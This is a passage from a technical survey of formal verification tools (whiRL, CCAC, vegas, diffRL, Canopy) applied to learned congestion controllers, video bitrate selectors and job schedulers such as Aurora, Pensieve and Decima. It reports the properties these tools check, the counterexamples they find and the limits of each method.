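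The results for Aurora are limits on a single decision, so they are simpler than this definition suggests. Aurora can lower its rate in excellent conditions, and Amir and colleagues used the tool to find out by how much. The tool tests whether the output can fall below some value, halves the remaining range according to the answer, and repeats until it reaches the required precision. The search takes a few seconds. If the limit were −0.4, for example, Aurora could never divide its rate by more than 1.01 in one step. An engineer might accept a decrease that small even though the original property fails.

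In a second search, Amir and colleagues looked for the loss histories that make Aurora fail to slow down. They trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until the copies earned similar rewards, then ran the search on each. The copies failed under different conditions, which could not be seen from their training rewards. Some failed only when the highest sending ratio in the history was at least twice the lowest, so they always slowed down under steady loss. Others slowed down reliably as long as every ratio stayed below some limit, however much the ratios varied, but could fail when the ratios went slightly above it.

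The tool can also let inputs that the engineer considers irrelevant take any value. If the property still holds, it holds for the full system too. For example, if a property could be proved for any values of the five oldest intervals, Aurora would need only the latest five to satisfy it.

### CCAC: checking a controller against a model of the network

The whiRL tools contain an exact copy of the neural network they check but almost no description of the Internet. CCAC, a tool for hand-written congestion controllers, has a much more detailed description of the path that packets take. Arun, Arashloo and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Formally Verifying Congestion Control Behavior*, represent the whole path as a queue followed by a fixed delay. The path can carry C bytes per second on average, but it can hold data back for up to D seconds. The total delivered by time t, written S(t), must satisfy

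C(t − D) − W(t − D) ≤ S(t) ≤ Ct − W(t),

where W(t) is the capacity wasted so far because the sender had too little data waiting. With C at 1 megabyte per second, D at 0.1 seconds and no waste, the path must deliver between 0.9 and 1 megabyte in the first second. It may drop packets only when the queue at the slowest link exceeds a set buffer size.

Within these limits, the path can behave in any way, such as holding back acknowledgements and then releasing them in a burst. CCAC assigns no probabilities to these behaviours and uses Z3, a general-purpose solver, to search for the most damaging one. Arun and colleagues chose this approach partly because nobody knows the true distribution of delays on the Internet, and partly because averages would hide the poor connections that interested them.

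CCAC found serious weaknesses in well-known algorithms:

- BBR looks for spare capacity by briefly sending faster. CCAC found a path on which this test is too weak to reveal the spare capacity, so BBR could go on using an arbitrarily small share of the link. After Arun and colleagues doubled the rate at which BBR releases packets, CCAC found no such case when the buffer was unlimited. Facebook had independently made the same change.
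- Copa slows down when it detects a lasting queue. On a path with one source of irregular delay, CCAC proved that it always uses at least 50% of the link in the long run. With several such sources in a row, its use of the link could fall almost to zero. Two of the paper's authors had designed Copa and had not foreseen this.
- The textbook method raises the congestion window steadily and halves it after a loss. CCAC found that the sender can release a burst of packets just after detecting losses. The burst causes another loss and another halving, and use of the link can fall to 50% even with a large buffer.

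Z3 could reliably answer queries of fewer than 20 time steps. To reach conclusions about unlimited time, Arun and colleagues combined several short proofs by hand. For Copa, they guessed a range of window sizes and queue lengths where it should settle. They then used CCAC to prove that Copa always moves towards this range from outside and that the range is an invariant, meaning Copa never leaves it once inside. The 50% guarantee follows from checking only the states within the range.

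CCAC can therefore be used to check how much of a link's capacity a controller will use, which cannot be expressed in whiRL. However, its versions of the algorithms are simplified. It also divides time into coarse steps and allows some behaviour that would be impossible in continuous time, so its counterexamples can be false alarms too. Arun and colleagues checked their counterexamples by hand and could match each one to something a real network might do.

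Deciding how harsh the modelled path should be is difficult. If its capacity could vary without limit, every algorithm would fail and nothing useful could be proved, so Arun and colleagues excluded behaviour that no controller could handle. In *Towards provably performant congestion control*, Agarwal, Arun and colleagues later concluded that even CCAC's model may be too harsh, because it lets a path absorb a burst without a visible queue, so the sender can't detect the congestion. They added a milder model in which the path can delay packets for no reason but can't conceal a queue in this way. They also note that recent learned controllers do not explicitly account for irregular delay, the same kind of disturbance that hurt Aurora on 1 ms links.

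Aurora would be hard to put into a model like CCAC's, which stays fast by using only linear relations. Aurora multiplies its current rate by a factor that depends on the network's output, and both the rate and the factor are unknowns. For Copa, Arun and colleagues replaced a similar product with a lookup table. Aurora would need the same kind of approximation at every step, along with another copy of its 48 neurons. Even then, the model would cover only one sender, because Z3 could not solve the version with several connections sharing a link, so it could not check whether Aurora leaves a fair share of the link to other traffic.

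## Proofs about job schedulers: DeepRM and Decima

whiRL could not work out how much of a link Aurora would use, because that depends on a network nobody can describe exactly. A job scheduler is easier to model. It controls the whole cluster, so when it starts a job with known needs, the next state follows almost directly. But Decima's neural network is much harder to analyse than Aurora's, and a scheduler's users may describe their jobs falsely to get ahead of others.

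### Four decisions by DeepRM

Eliyahu and colleagues used whiRL to check DeepRM on a cluster with 10 units of processor and 10 of memory. A small job needs one unit of each for one time step, and a large job needs the whole cluster for 20 steps. Each property they checked covers a single decision.

| Property | Share of cluster in use | Jobs waiting | Required decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half | Five small | Start a job |
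| 2 | None | One large | Start the job |
| 3 | All | Five small | Wait |
| 4 | All | Five large | Wait |

Each check took several seconds. Three of the four properties failed, including properties 3 and 4, but it is unclear whether property 1 or property 2 held. Eliyahu and colleagues write that they verified property 1, and they list property 2 among the failures. But they describe the verified result as a proof that DeepRM starts a single large job on an empty cluster, which is property 2.

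Those two failures, in which DeepRM tries to start jobs on a full cluster, may be harmless. In the simulator that Mao and colleagues built for DeepRM, choosing a job that does not fit has the same effect as waiting, so nothing starts and the clock moves on one step. A large job fits only if the entire 20-step plan is empty, so choosing one on a full cluster is equivalent to waiting. A small job may fit later in the plan, in which case the simulator books it for the first step with enough room.

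DeepRM was therefore not trained to satisfy property 4, because an impossible choice and a decision to wait earned the same reward. The failure would matter only if an engineer connected the network to software that did not reject impossible choices.

Waiting while the cluster has room could do more damage, but it is sometimes sensible. Suppose property 2 is the one that failed. Holding back a 20-step job for one step adds 1/20 to the total penalty. If DeepRM starts the job and a one-step job arrives a step later, the small job must wait 19 steps, which adds 19. Waiting therefore makes sense when small jobs are likely to arrive soon, and DeepRM was already known to keep capacity free for them. The real danger is that the large job never runs, which a property about one decision cannot rule out. The k-induction method in whiRL 2.0 is meant for such questions, but Amir and colleagues did not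 use it on DeepRM.

The small and large test jobs were also unlike any in the workload that Mao and colleagues describe, where every job needs between a quarter and a half of one resource, very little of the other, and at most 15 time steps. If Eliyahu and colleagues trained their copy on a similar workload, they were testing how it handled unfamiliar jobs.

### How Decima reads a job

DeepRM's inputs have a fixed size, but Decima has to handle any number of jobs, each with its own arrangement of stages, so it uses a graph neural network. Such a network applies the same small calculations at every point of a graph and passes the results along the connections.

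For each stage v, Mao and colleagues start with a list of measurements, x_v, and compute a summary

e_v = g[Σ f(e_u)] + x_v,

where the sum covers every stage u that directly depends on v. Both f and g are small neural networks. The calculation begins with the job's last stages and works back to the first, so the summary of an early stage reflects all the work that must follow it.

Suppose a stage with 4 seconds of work leads to two independent stages, one with 3 seconds and one with 5. Adding the three gives the total work, 12 seconds. The longest chain, which limits how soon the job can finish, takes 4 + 5 = 9 seconds. Computing that length requires taking the larger of two values, which f alone cannot do. Mao and colleagues found that adding g was critical for learning good schedules.

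Another network scores each runnable stage using the summaries of each stage, each job and the whole cluster, and the highest-scoring stage runs next.

This design keeps the number of weights low but makes verification difficult. Eliyahu and colleagues listed Decima as having 48 neurons, but a verification engine has to write out every use of f and g separately. In the tests described below, the resulting networks had a median of 5,845 units for lists of five jobs and 10,997 for lists of ten. They were 140 layers deep, whereas most engines are designed for fewer than 20. The network also changes shape whenever a job arrives or a stage finishes, so a proof for one set of jobs does not cover the next.

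### What counts as cheating

*Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers* (Wu, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) presents vegas, a tool for checking Decima. The main property it checks is strategy-proofness, meaning that users cannot gain by misstating their jobs. First-in-first-out scheduling has this property because it ignores job size, but a neural network that takes size into account might not.

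The check begins with a particular list of jobs and picks one, B, that Decima would not run next if everyone were honest. For each runnable stage of B, let d be the true total duration of its tasks and n the true number of tasks. B's owner may report any d′ and n′ that satisfy

d ≤ d′ ≤ αd, n ≤ n′ ≤ αn, and d′/n′ ≥ d/n.

The limit α sets how far the owner can exaggerate. The last condition prevents the average task from looking shorter than it is. Decima is strategy-proof for this list and this job if no allowed report gives any stage of B the highest score. An allowed report may still change the decision in favour of a third job.

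A made-up scheduler shows how a user could gain by misreporting a job's duration. It has one machine and gives each job a priority of |D − 30|, where D is the reported duration in seconds. This rule favours short jobs, as intended, but it also favours very long ones. A network could easily learn a similar rule if its training data contained few long jobs.

| | Honest report | B exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
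| A's reported duration and score | 10 s, score 20 | 10 s, score 20 |
| B's reported duration and score | 20 s, score 10 | 60 s, score 30 |
| Job that runs first | A | B |
| A finishes after | 10 s | 30 s |
| B finishes after | 30 s | 20 s |

B consists of ten 2-second tasks, but its owner claims each takes 6 seconds. As a result, B finishes 10 seconds earlier and A finishes 20 seconds later, which raises the average completion time from 20 to 25 seconds.

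The result also depends on α. If α is 2, B's owner can report at most 40 seconds, so B's score never exceeds 10 and the property holds. If α is 20, any report above 50 seconds violates it.

The definition leaves out some obvious ways to cheat. It allows only exaggeration, yet Decima tends to finish short jobs early, so a dishonest user would probably try to make a job look smaller. It also covers only Decima's choice of which stage runs next, though a user might also gain by exaggerating to influence its other output, the limit on how many machines a job may use. But lying may be harder in practice than in the definition. Mao and colleagues suggest that the duration figures could come from earlier runs of the same job, in which case a user might have to add real work to the job.

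### How vegas checks a decision

vegas starts with a quick approximation and turns to an exact search only if that fails. The approximation takes the range of possible inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain each unit's value. If the ranges of the final scores show that B cannot win, the property holds.

The ranges are often too wide. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and a later unit computes x − x. The result is always 0, but an engine that tracks only ranges gets −1 to 1. vegas also tracks some relations between units, which narrows the ranges, but errors still build up and can grow exponentially with depth.

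Wu and colleagues therefore added a backward pass. It starts from the assumption that the property fails and works back from the scores to find what value each earlier unit would need. In their small example, a failure would require one unit to be at −1.5 or below, but the forward pass had already bounded it between −0.1 and 1. No input can meet both conditions, so the property holds.

If the backward pass finds no contradiction, it still narrows the ranges, and another forward pass can start from the narrower ones. vegas usually stops within six rounds. An exact solver then tries the combinations of cases that remain.

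A second technique saves work when B has several runnable stages. vegas has to show that none of them can win, and it can check them together because they all pass through the same scoring network. In another of Wu and colleagues' examples, the summaries of three stages lie between −2 and 2, −1 and 3, and 3 and 5. vegas checks an imaginary stage whose summary can be anything from −2 to 5. If that stage cannot win, none of the three can. If the check fails, vegas checks the third stage separately and repeats the combined check for the other two with the narrower range from −2 to 3.

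### What vegas found in Decima

Wu and colleagues trained their own copy of Decima with the published code. They ran it on lists of five and ten jobs until a third of the stages had been scheduled, looking for moments when the two leading jobs had similar scores. They treated the second job as B and let its owner exaggerate by a factor of up to 20. This produced 298 queries, each with a limit of one hour on 32 processor threads.

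| Method | Solved, five jobs (of 66) | Solved, ten jobs (of 232) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass, then exact search | 26 | 207 |
| One backward pass added | 46 | 224 |
| Repeated passes | 49 | 226 |

The full method solved 92% of the queries. Those it solved took about 13 minutes on average with five jobs and 5 minutes with ten. Surprisingly, the shorter lists took longer, and Wu and colleagues do not explain why.

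Most of the improvement came from the first backward pass. Repeating the passes solved five more queries but raised the average time on ten-job queries from 206 to 324 seconds. Treating stages as a group roughly halved the total time on ten-job queries in which B had at least four runnable stages.

In a separate test without the exact solver, and with exaggeration limited to 8 times, the forward pass alone proved none of the 298 cases, while repeated passes in both directions proved 119. The backward pass therefore helps prove cases even without the solver, in addition to speeding the solver up.

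Wu and colleagues report 257 proofs, 20 violations and 28 unanswered queries. These add up to 305 rather than 298, so at least one figure is wrong. Roughly 85% of the queries ended in a proof and 7% in a violation.

Decima's violation rate is probably below 7% in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues deliberately chose close decisions, where a small change in score could alter the outcome. They also did not measure how much sooner a cheating user's job would finish. Running one stage earlier may save little time if the rest of the job still has to wait.

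Each proof covers every exaggeration up to the limit, but only for one list of jobs. A proof for a range of honest job sizes would need a second copy of the network to establish what Decima would have done without the lie. The condition d′/n′ ≥ d/n would also stop being linear, because d and n would no longer be fixed. Wu and colleagues describe how to handle both complications but leave the work for later.

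### Five decisions in a row

A false report might not get a stage scheduled next but might get one scheduled a few decisions later. So vegas also checks whether exaggerating can get one of B's stages into the first five scheduled when an honest report would get none in. It finds every job stage that could go first under some allowed report, then every stage that could follow each of those, and so on. It drops a sequence as soon as that sequence can no longer lead to a violation.

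Two decisions in a row must both be possible under the same false report. If vegas ignores the first decision when it checks the second, it includes sequences that could never happen. This occurred in 30 of the 55 starting states that Wu and colleagues tried. In one of them, only two sequences were possible, but vegas explored 203 when it ignored the first decision.

Keeping a full copy of the network for every decision avoids the mistake but takes much longer. Wu and colleagues reduced the time with a method they call proof transfer, although it reuses the description of the network rather than a finished proof. Running a stage usually changes only the job it belongs to, so vegas can reuse the stage summaries it has already written out for the other jobs.

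Finding all five-step sequences took 19 minutes on average with proof transfer, and every case finished within the two-hour limit. With full copies, the search took at least an hour on average, and 15 of the 55 cases ran out of time.

Wu and colleagues then checked strategy-proofness in the 30 states where the less careful method had gone wrong, allowing exaggeration of up to 10 times. The exact method proved the property in 22 states and found a violation in the other eight. The less careful method proved it in 19 and could not confirm any violations. Violations were more common than in the single-decision tests, but this is not strong evidence that longer sequences are riskier, because these states were chosen for having several possible outcomes. The test also assumed that no new jobs arrived during the five decisions.

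They used the same 30 states to test a possible explanation for Decima's good performance. Moving a machine between jobs takes time, so Decima might do well by staying with one job. They checked a property called 2-locality, under which a scheduler that switches to a new job must run at least two of that job's stages in a row if two are left. The property held in 13 states and failed in 17, so Decima does not follow it consistently. That is not necessarily a fault, since switching can be the better choice.

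### Later work on graph networks and schedulers

Marabou, the general engine inside whiRL, can also analyze Decima. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes how a user encodes the graph network as constraints, from which the engine derives the layers. Marabou proved strategy-proofness for the vast majority of job lists and found violations in some, which agrees with the vegas results. The summary gives no counts, so it adds little to the estimate of how often Decima fails.

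*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) presents GNNEV, a tool that can check what happens when someone adds or removes connections in a graph or changes the measurements. This could be useful for schedulers, because a user might misstate which stages depend on one another, and vegas keeps those dependencies fixed. However, the tests used graphs of citations, fraud and chemical compounds, and checked only whether a classification stayed the same. Work on controllers has often used simpler networks. For example, Zangooei and colleagues evaluated their 2026 method only on fully connected networks.

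Proofs about hand-written schedulers can be much more general. *A Comparative Formal Verification Framework for General-Purpose CPU Scheduling in Rocq* (2026) uses Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify six scheduling rules, including first-in-first-out and shortest-job-first. Because such rules are short, a proof can cover every possible list of jobs instead of one list at a time.

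Another approach is to learn only part of the scheduler. *Learning to Score* (2026) raises the question of whether a fully learned scheduler is safe in production. It keeps an existing scheduler, which ranks its options with several hand-written scoring functions, and uses reinforcement learning only to set each function's weight.

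## diffRL: checking a controller over ranges of network conditions

Each proof about Decima covers one list of jobs, and whiRL's results for Aurora cover only the extreme conditions that an engineer picked in advance. Ordinary states mostly go unchecked because nobody knows the right action for them. diffRL, a framework Zangooei and colleagues presented in 2026, avoids the need to know the right action by comparing two decisions by the same controller. An engineer may not know which bitrate Pensieve should choose, but can expect it not to choose a much lower one when the connection gets slightly faster.

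### Checks around a single state

Earlier checks usually each started from a single state. In *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification*, Dethise, Canini and Narodytska (2021) examined Pensieve near two states. They made up the first, with constant throughput and an average buffer level, so the right choice was clear. The second was a borderline case from test data, in which Pensieve gave high probabilities to several bitrates. For each state, they searched for the smallest disturbance, measured as a share of each input's full range, that would change the most probable choice.

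| Inputs that may change | Clear state | Borderline state |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 8.1% | 4.2% |
| Throughput and download times | 20.0% | 6.2% |
| Throughput only | 28.8% | 8.5% |
| Buffer only | 33.5% | 14.0% |

Each search took between 16 seconds and about 9 minutes. No combination of changes smaller than 8.1% can alter that decision, but this guarantee applies to only one of infinitely many states.

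Dethise and colleagues also let some inputs take any value. Wrong segment sizes never changed the choice in either state, even if the 750 kbps version of the next segment appeared to be as large as the 4,300 kbps version. This made Pensieve robust to errors in those inputs, but it also meant Pensieve did not use useful information, since a larger segment takes longer to download.

Zangooei and colleagues call such checks point properties, and put UINT, a 2023 verification tool, in the same group because it tests robustness around specific inputs. Their claim that earlier tools can check only point properties is overstated, because Dethise and colleagues also proved a much broader result about 1,200 kbps, one of the two bitrates that Pensieve avoids. If the last four throughput readings are all 1,200 kbps, that bitrate is never the most probable choice, whatever the other 21 inputs are. Pensieve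 occasionally chooses it, but only when it picks actions at random according to their probabilities.

That proof covers a wide range of states, but Dethise and colleagues had to specify in advance a bitrate that they already suspected Pensieve neglected. diffRL does not require specifying a particular state or action.

### Comparing two decisions

diffRL gives one copy of the controller a state x and a second copy the state x + s, where s is a small change. Every property has the form

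f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d, for every x in X and every s with lᵢ ≤ sᵢ ≤ uᵢ.

Here π is the policy and X is the whole range of states under test. The limits lᵢ and uᵢ set how far input i may change, f measures the difference between the two actions, and d is the tolerance.

Robustness means that small changes to the inputs should not cause a large change in the action. Every input may move up or down by as much as ε, and the property is

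|π(x) − π(x + s)| ≤ d.

Monotonicity means that raising one input should move the action only in the expected direction. For an action that should rise with input i, the property is

π(x) − π(x + s) ≤ d,

where sᵢ lies between 0 and ε and the other inputs stay the same. (The general formula in the paper subtracts the other way round, which would limit rises instead of drops, but its Pensieve example forbids drops.)

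An engineer can also exclude states in which a surprising action would be reasonable. For example, if a sender's bandwidth readings fell steadily until the latest one, which rose, slowing down might still be sensible. A few linear conditions on x can remove such histories from the test.

### Six forbidden pairs for Pensieve

Pensieve's network scores each of the six bitrates, and the controller picks the one with the highest score. Verification engines work best when the highest-scoring output is specified in advance, but here it depends on the state. diffRL therefore lists every pair of choices that would break the property and sends the engine a separate query for each pair.

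One property requires that higher measured throughput should not make Pensieve choose a much lower bitrate. With a tolerance of 3, there are six forbidden pairs:

| Choice at the original throughput | Forbidden choices at the higher throughput |
|---|---|
| 1,850 kbps | 300 kbps |
| 2,850 kbps | 300 or 750 kbps |
| 4,300 kbps | 300, 750 or 1,200 kbps |

For the pair 4,300 and 300, the engine searches for an x and an s that give 4,300 kbps the highest score in the first copy and 300 kbps the highest score in the second. The property holds over the whole range exactly when all six pairs are impossible, so checking each pair separately is equivalent to checking the whole property.

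The paper defines a violation as a drop of more than d levels, but three of the six pairs it lists are drops of exactly three. The list therefore fits a rule that forbids drops of at least d. With n possible actions, that rule gives (n − d)(n − d + 1)/2 pairs, or 3 × 4/2 = 6 for Pensieve. The robustness property has 12 pairs because it also forbids rises of the same size.

This tolerance is generous, since Pensieve could respond to a faster connection by dropping from 4,300 to 1,850 kbps and still pass. The property also limits the drop only over one small change, which was at most 0.01 in the tests. A policy could therefore pass while falling from 4,300 to 1,850, then 750, then 300 kbps as the throughput input rose by less than 0.03 in total. Forbidding every drop would close this gap, because a bitrate that never falls over a small step cannot fall over a series of them. That would take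 15 queries instead of six, and the extra ones might be harder to solve.

Another gap is that the test raises throughput while holding download time fixed. Pensieve receives both as inputs, and on a real connection, higher throughput shortens the download time for a segment of the same size. A proof therefore does not cover the case where both change together. diffRL's formula allows several inputs to change at once, so an engineer could write a more realistic test.

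### Pensieve: the smaller network was easier to check

Zangooei and colleagues trained two versions of Pensieve, one with 128 neurons in each hidden block (103,174 weights) and the other with 64 (27,142 weights). Their rewards were nearly identical throughout training. With a limit of ten minutes per query, the engines left about 45% fewer queries unresolved for the smaller network, so in this case the extra weights made verification harder without improving performance.

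The tests covered the middle 60%, the middle 80% or all of each input's range. The engines resolved most queries at the two narrower settings, but many more queries timed out at the full range. Besides the throughput property, the tests checked robustness and a second monotonicity property, which says that a fuller buffer should not make Pensieve choose a much lower bitrate. The networks did especially well on this buffer property, and the engines proved most of its queries safe at the narrower settings.

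The narrower settings leave out both ends of every range. At 60%, for example, an input that runs from 0 to 10 can take values only from 2 to 8. The test therefore excludes nearly empty buffers and very slow connections, where a bad choice is most likely to stop the video.

Zangooei and colleagues also repeated the checks during training. Early versions of the larger network violated the throughput property more often than later ones, but a few violations remained at the end. Some queries that the engines had proved safe became unsafe after more training, with no sign of the change in the reward curve. A property proved partway through training may therefore no longer hold at the end, unless the training itself enforces it.

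### CMARS: from 3 units to 29

CMARS divides a mobile network's radio capacity among slices, which are groups of users with similar needs and a guaranteed level of service. It chooses how many units of capacity to give a slice, aiming to meet the guarantees with as few units as possible. Its 19 inputs include signal quality, recent failures to meet the guarantee and the demand from other slices.

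One monotonicity property requires that CMARS not give a slice much more capacity when demand from the other slices rises. Another requires that it not give a slice much less capacity when that slice's signal gets worse. The robustness property covers small changes to all the inputs.

| Units CMARS can allocate | Tolerance | Queries per monotonicity property | Queries for robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
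| 15 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 30 | 16 | 105 | 210 |

The engines found robustness violations that would be hard to guess. In one, an input change of 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the allocation from 3 of 30 units to 29. The cell had little traffic and few active devices, so the extra units might not have deprived anyone, but CMARS would have wasted most of the capacity it was supposed to save.

Another violation could do more harm. In a busier state, with queues about half full and some recent failures to meet the guarantee, a small change cut the allocation from 9 units to 1. If measurement noise caused such a change, users already getting poor service would lose nearly all their capacity until the next decision.

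An engineer using point properties would have had to choose one of these states to test, and neither looks extreme enough to attract attention. The engines also found violations of the two monotonicity properties, and Zangooei and colleagues think the training data contained too few examples of the states involved. They did not measure how often CMARS meets such states on a running network, and the counterexamples alone do not show this.

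diffRL also compared networks with two and three hidden layers. With 15 possible allocations, the deeper network broke the properties much more often, but with 30, both depths did well. The paper reports only one network of each design, and whiRL 2.0 had already found that copies of Aurora trained on the same data could fail under different conditions. The difference may therefore come from chance in training as much as from depth.

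### Aurora: safe in the middle of the range

These tests used another version of Aurora retrained with ReLUs. It takes three intervals of history instead of ten, so it has nine inputs, but its hidden layers are much larger than the original's, with 128 neurons each.

Aurora's network outputs one number, the mean of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. Training samples actions from this distribution. Aurora has no discrete actions to pair up, so diffRL compares the means for the original and changed states. If the change should not make Aurora slow down, diffRL reports a violation when the mean is at least 0.25 for the original state and at most −0.25 for the changed one.

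If Aurora picks its actions at random, the chance of speeding up in the first state and slowing down in the second is then at least

Φ(0.25/0.5)² ≈ 0.69² ≈ 0.48,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The paper gives about 40%, but its own formula gives 48%. If Aurora always uses the average, the reversal is certain. It may still be small. With the original Aurora's scaling factor of 0.025, an action of 0.25 raises the rate by about 0.6%, and −0.25 lowers it by about the same amount. The paper does not report how large the reversals were.

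diffRL checked three properties of Aurora this way. The first two are that Aurora should not switch to slowing down when a larger share of packets gets through, or when delay moves closer to its minimum. The third is that small changes to all nine inputs should not make it switch between speeding up and slowing down. All three engines proved all three properties for the middle 70% of each input's range. For the full range, mixed-integer programming found violations of all three properties, and the other two engines ran out of time.

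The 70% result covers only about 4% of the volume of the input space, because a state lies in the tested region only if each of the nine inputs is in the middle 70% of its range (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04). For Pensieve, which has 25 inputs, the middle 80% of every range would cover about 0.4% of the volume.

Real traffic does not fill this space evenly, so the middle 4% could contain far more or far less than 4% of the states that Aurora encounters. It may well miss some very common states. The latency ratio cannot fall below 1 and stays close to 1 on a link with no queue, so if the tested range starts at 1, trimming it excludes uncongested links. Trimming the range for the share of packets delivered could likewise exclude connections that lose no packets.

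Because the middle region is safe, every violation starts from a state with at least one input near one end of its range. That state might be a rare disaster or an ordinary idle link, and an engineer would need to inspect the counterexample to tell which.

### Why the engines solve different queries

diffRL can send the same query to several engines, and they often disagree about which queries they can finish. For the larger Pensieve network, only one of the two engines in use could resolve about 60% of the queries that were resolved at all. For the smaller network, the share was about 35%. (Marabou took no part in this test because it could not handle the way this version of Pensieve splits up its inputs.)

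Mixed-integer programming turns the network into linear equations in which some variables must be whole numbers. Dethise and colleagues used this method too. If t is the total that reaches a ReLU and y is its output, the encoding is

y − r = t, with y ≥ 0 and r ≥ 0.

A variable z, either 0 or 1, selects the case. When z is 1, r must be 0, so y equals t. When z is 0, y must be 0. For example, a total of t = 4 gives y = 4 and r = 0, while t = −2 gives y = 0 and r = 2.

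The solver must find suitable values for all the z variables, which gets harder as their number grows. Zangooei and colleagues first calculated which ReLUs could not change case within the range under test and removed their z variables. This helps most with small networks and narrow ranges. For CMARS with two hidden layers, mixed-integer programming was the only method that resolved every query, but with three layers it began to time out.

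Alpha-beta-CROWN calculates limits on each neuron's value, layer by layer, much as vegas does for Decima. If the limits are too loose to settle the query, it divides the problem into smaller parts and tries each one. When the limits rule out a violation across a large part of the range, it can discard that part at once, which makes it good at proofs. Zangooei and colleagues found that dividing the input ranges worked better than dividing the ReLU cases. They also extended the tool to use the output conditions to tighten the limits at the same time.

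Marabou works through the ReLU cases and can split a query into independent parts that run in parallel. It was often better at finding violations, and on the three-layer CMARS network with 15 allocations it found up to 30% more than mixed-integer programming. On most CMARS networks, alpha-beta-CROWN proved more queries safe than Marabou but found fewer violations.

This ranking could change on other hardware, because Zangooei and colleagues list only a CPU for their experiments, while alpha-beta-CROWN's main calculations are designed to run on GPUs.

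### What the verification contests add

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) gives teams the same networks and properties to check and a choice of equally priced machines. Its results suggest that verification engines have improved a lot. In 2017, checking properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks could take days, and some checks never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 collision-avoidance queries, with a limit of 116 seconds per query.

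The contest also includes systems networks from the *NN4SysBench* collection (Lin, He and colleagues, 2024). According to its website, the full collection covers six tasks: congestion control, adaptive bitrate, job scheduling and three tasks from data storage and databases. The researchers found that existing engines had limited support for such networks, so they also built a version that the engines could handle.

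The 2026 contest used 11 of these networks, five for adaptive bitrate and six for databases. The properties included limits on prediction error and the same kind of monotonicity that diffRL checks. Alpha-beta-CROWN, which won the contest, proved all 194 queries.

| Tool | Systems queries proved (of 194) |
|---|---|
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | 194 |
| Vibecheck | 184 |
| PyRAT | 163 |
| NeuralSAT | 121 |
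| n2v | 37 |

Vibecheck came second overall. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

The perfect score is stronger evidence about the engines than about learned controllers. The organisers of the systems benchmark adapted both the networks and the properties to suit the contest. For example, they replaced one database design's tree of small networks with a single larger network that was easier to encode. The contest set also has no congestion controllers or schedulers. All 194 properties held, so the set does not show how often real controllers fail.

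Comparisons between two decisions are becoming easier to submit to an engine. The contest's old file format could not describe a property that used the same network twice, so researchers had to join the copies into one network. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a more expressive format, which the 2026 contest adopted. One new set of 50 queries tested monotonicity on the aircraft networks, and four tools found counterexamples to all 50 properties. Researchers are also developing dedicated methods for such comparisons, as in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026).

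These advances may let engineers resolve some of the queries that timed out in diffRL's full-range tests, but they will still have to decide which properties matter.

### A controller that never reacts

A version of Pensieve that always fetched video at 300 kbps would pass every robustness and monotonicity test in diffRL, because the two copies being compared would always choose the same action and the difference between them would be 0. But viewers with decent connections would get needlessly low-quality video.

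Zangooei and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They reply that the properties are safety checks for a controller that already earns a high reward, which a controller stuck at 300 kbps would not. This is a good answer for conditions where the reward has been measured, but a weaker one for unfamiliar conditions, which are the main reason for using verification. A controller could adapt well on the training traces but stop responding to throughput outside the range they cover, and neither the reward nor the monotonicity test would reveal it.

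To catch that fault, a property must require the controller to react. One such property, checked with whiRL, is that Aurora eventually raises its rate on an excellent link, though this covers a sequence of decisions. diffRL's formula could express a similar requirement for a single decision, such as that Pensieve choose a higher bitrate after a large rise in throughput. The second copy in the formula can also be a different policy. Zangooei and colleagues suggest comparing a controller with a trusted baseline to find states where the two choose very different actions, but they have not yet tested this. A controller stuck at 300 kbps would fail this comparison in any state where the baseline chose a high bitrate.

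## Canopy: training a congestion controller against a verifier

whiRL and diffRL check a controller after training. If a property fails, the engineer gets a counterexample but no direct way to repair the network, and a retrained copy may fail again. Canopy moves the check into training and rewards the controller for getting closer to a proof. Yang and colleagues released the method in 2024 as C3 and renamed it for a 2026 paper, *Canopy*. The results below come from the 2024 version.

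### Two faults in Orca

Yang and colleagues started from Orca, in which a neural network periodically rescales the congestion window that TCP Cubic computes. They built test traces with frequent changes in capacity and found two ways to make Orca fail.

Measurement noise can make Orca leave much of a link unused. On a trace where Orca normally used most of the capacity, changing each delay reading by a random amount of up to 5% caused it to keep its window small even when the measured delay was low. Errors of this size can occur in practice, for example when a receiver briefly holds back its acknowledgements.

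The other fault appeared without any noise. About 17 seconds into a different trace, delay was low and Cubic computed a large window to fill the link, but Orca kept cutting the window to less than half of Cubic's value, and its sending rate stayed low for a long time. Orca could also raise the window quickly when it should not.

Yang and colleagues blame the limits of training. Orca never visits some states, no matter how many traces it trains on, so the reward cannot correct how it would act in them.

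### The properties

They wrote a performance property against the second fault and a robustness property against the first, and trained a separate controller for each.

The performance property consists of two rules based on queuing delay, which is scaled from 0 to 1. The window must not grow if every recent delay reading is between 0.75 and 1 (the high-delay rule), and it must not shrink if every recent reading is between 0 and 0.25 (the low-delay rule).

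Whether a decision obeys these rules also depends on Cubic, because the new window is the window Cubic computes multiplied by 2^(2a), where a is the network's output. Suppose the last window was 60 packets and delay is low, so the new window must be at least 60. If Cubic computes 120, the network can at most halve it, so a must be at least −0.5. If Cubic has just cut its window to 42 after a loss, the network has to raise it back to at least 60, which requires an a of about 0.26 or more.

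The low-delay rule ignores packet loss, so it can conflict with a property from the whiRL study. Eliyahu and colleagues wanted Aurora to slow down when half its packets were missing and delay was close to its minimum. Canopy's rule forbids shrinking the window in the same conditions. Slowing down is right if a tiny buffer is overflowing, but not if the link loses packets at random.

The robustness property requires that an error of up to 5% in the measured delay change the window by no more than 1%:

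|w(s′) − w(s)| ≤ 0.01 × w(s).

Here w is the window the controller would set, s is the measured state, and s′ is the same state with its delay readings multiplied by any number from 0.95 to 1.05.

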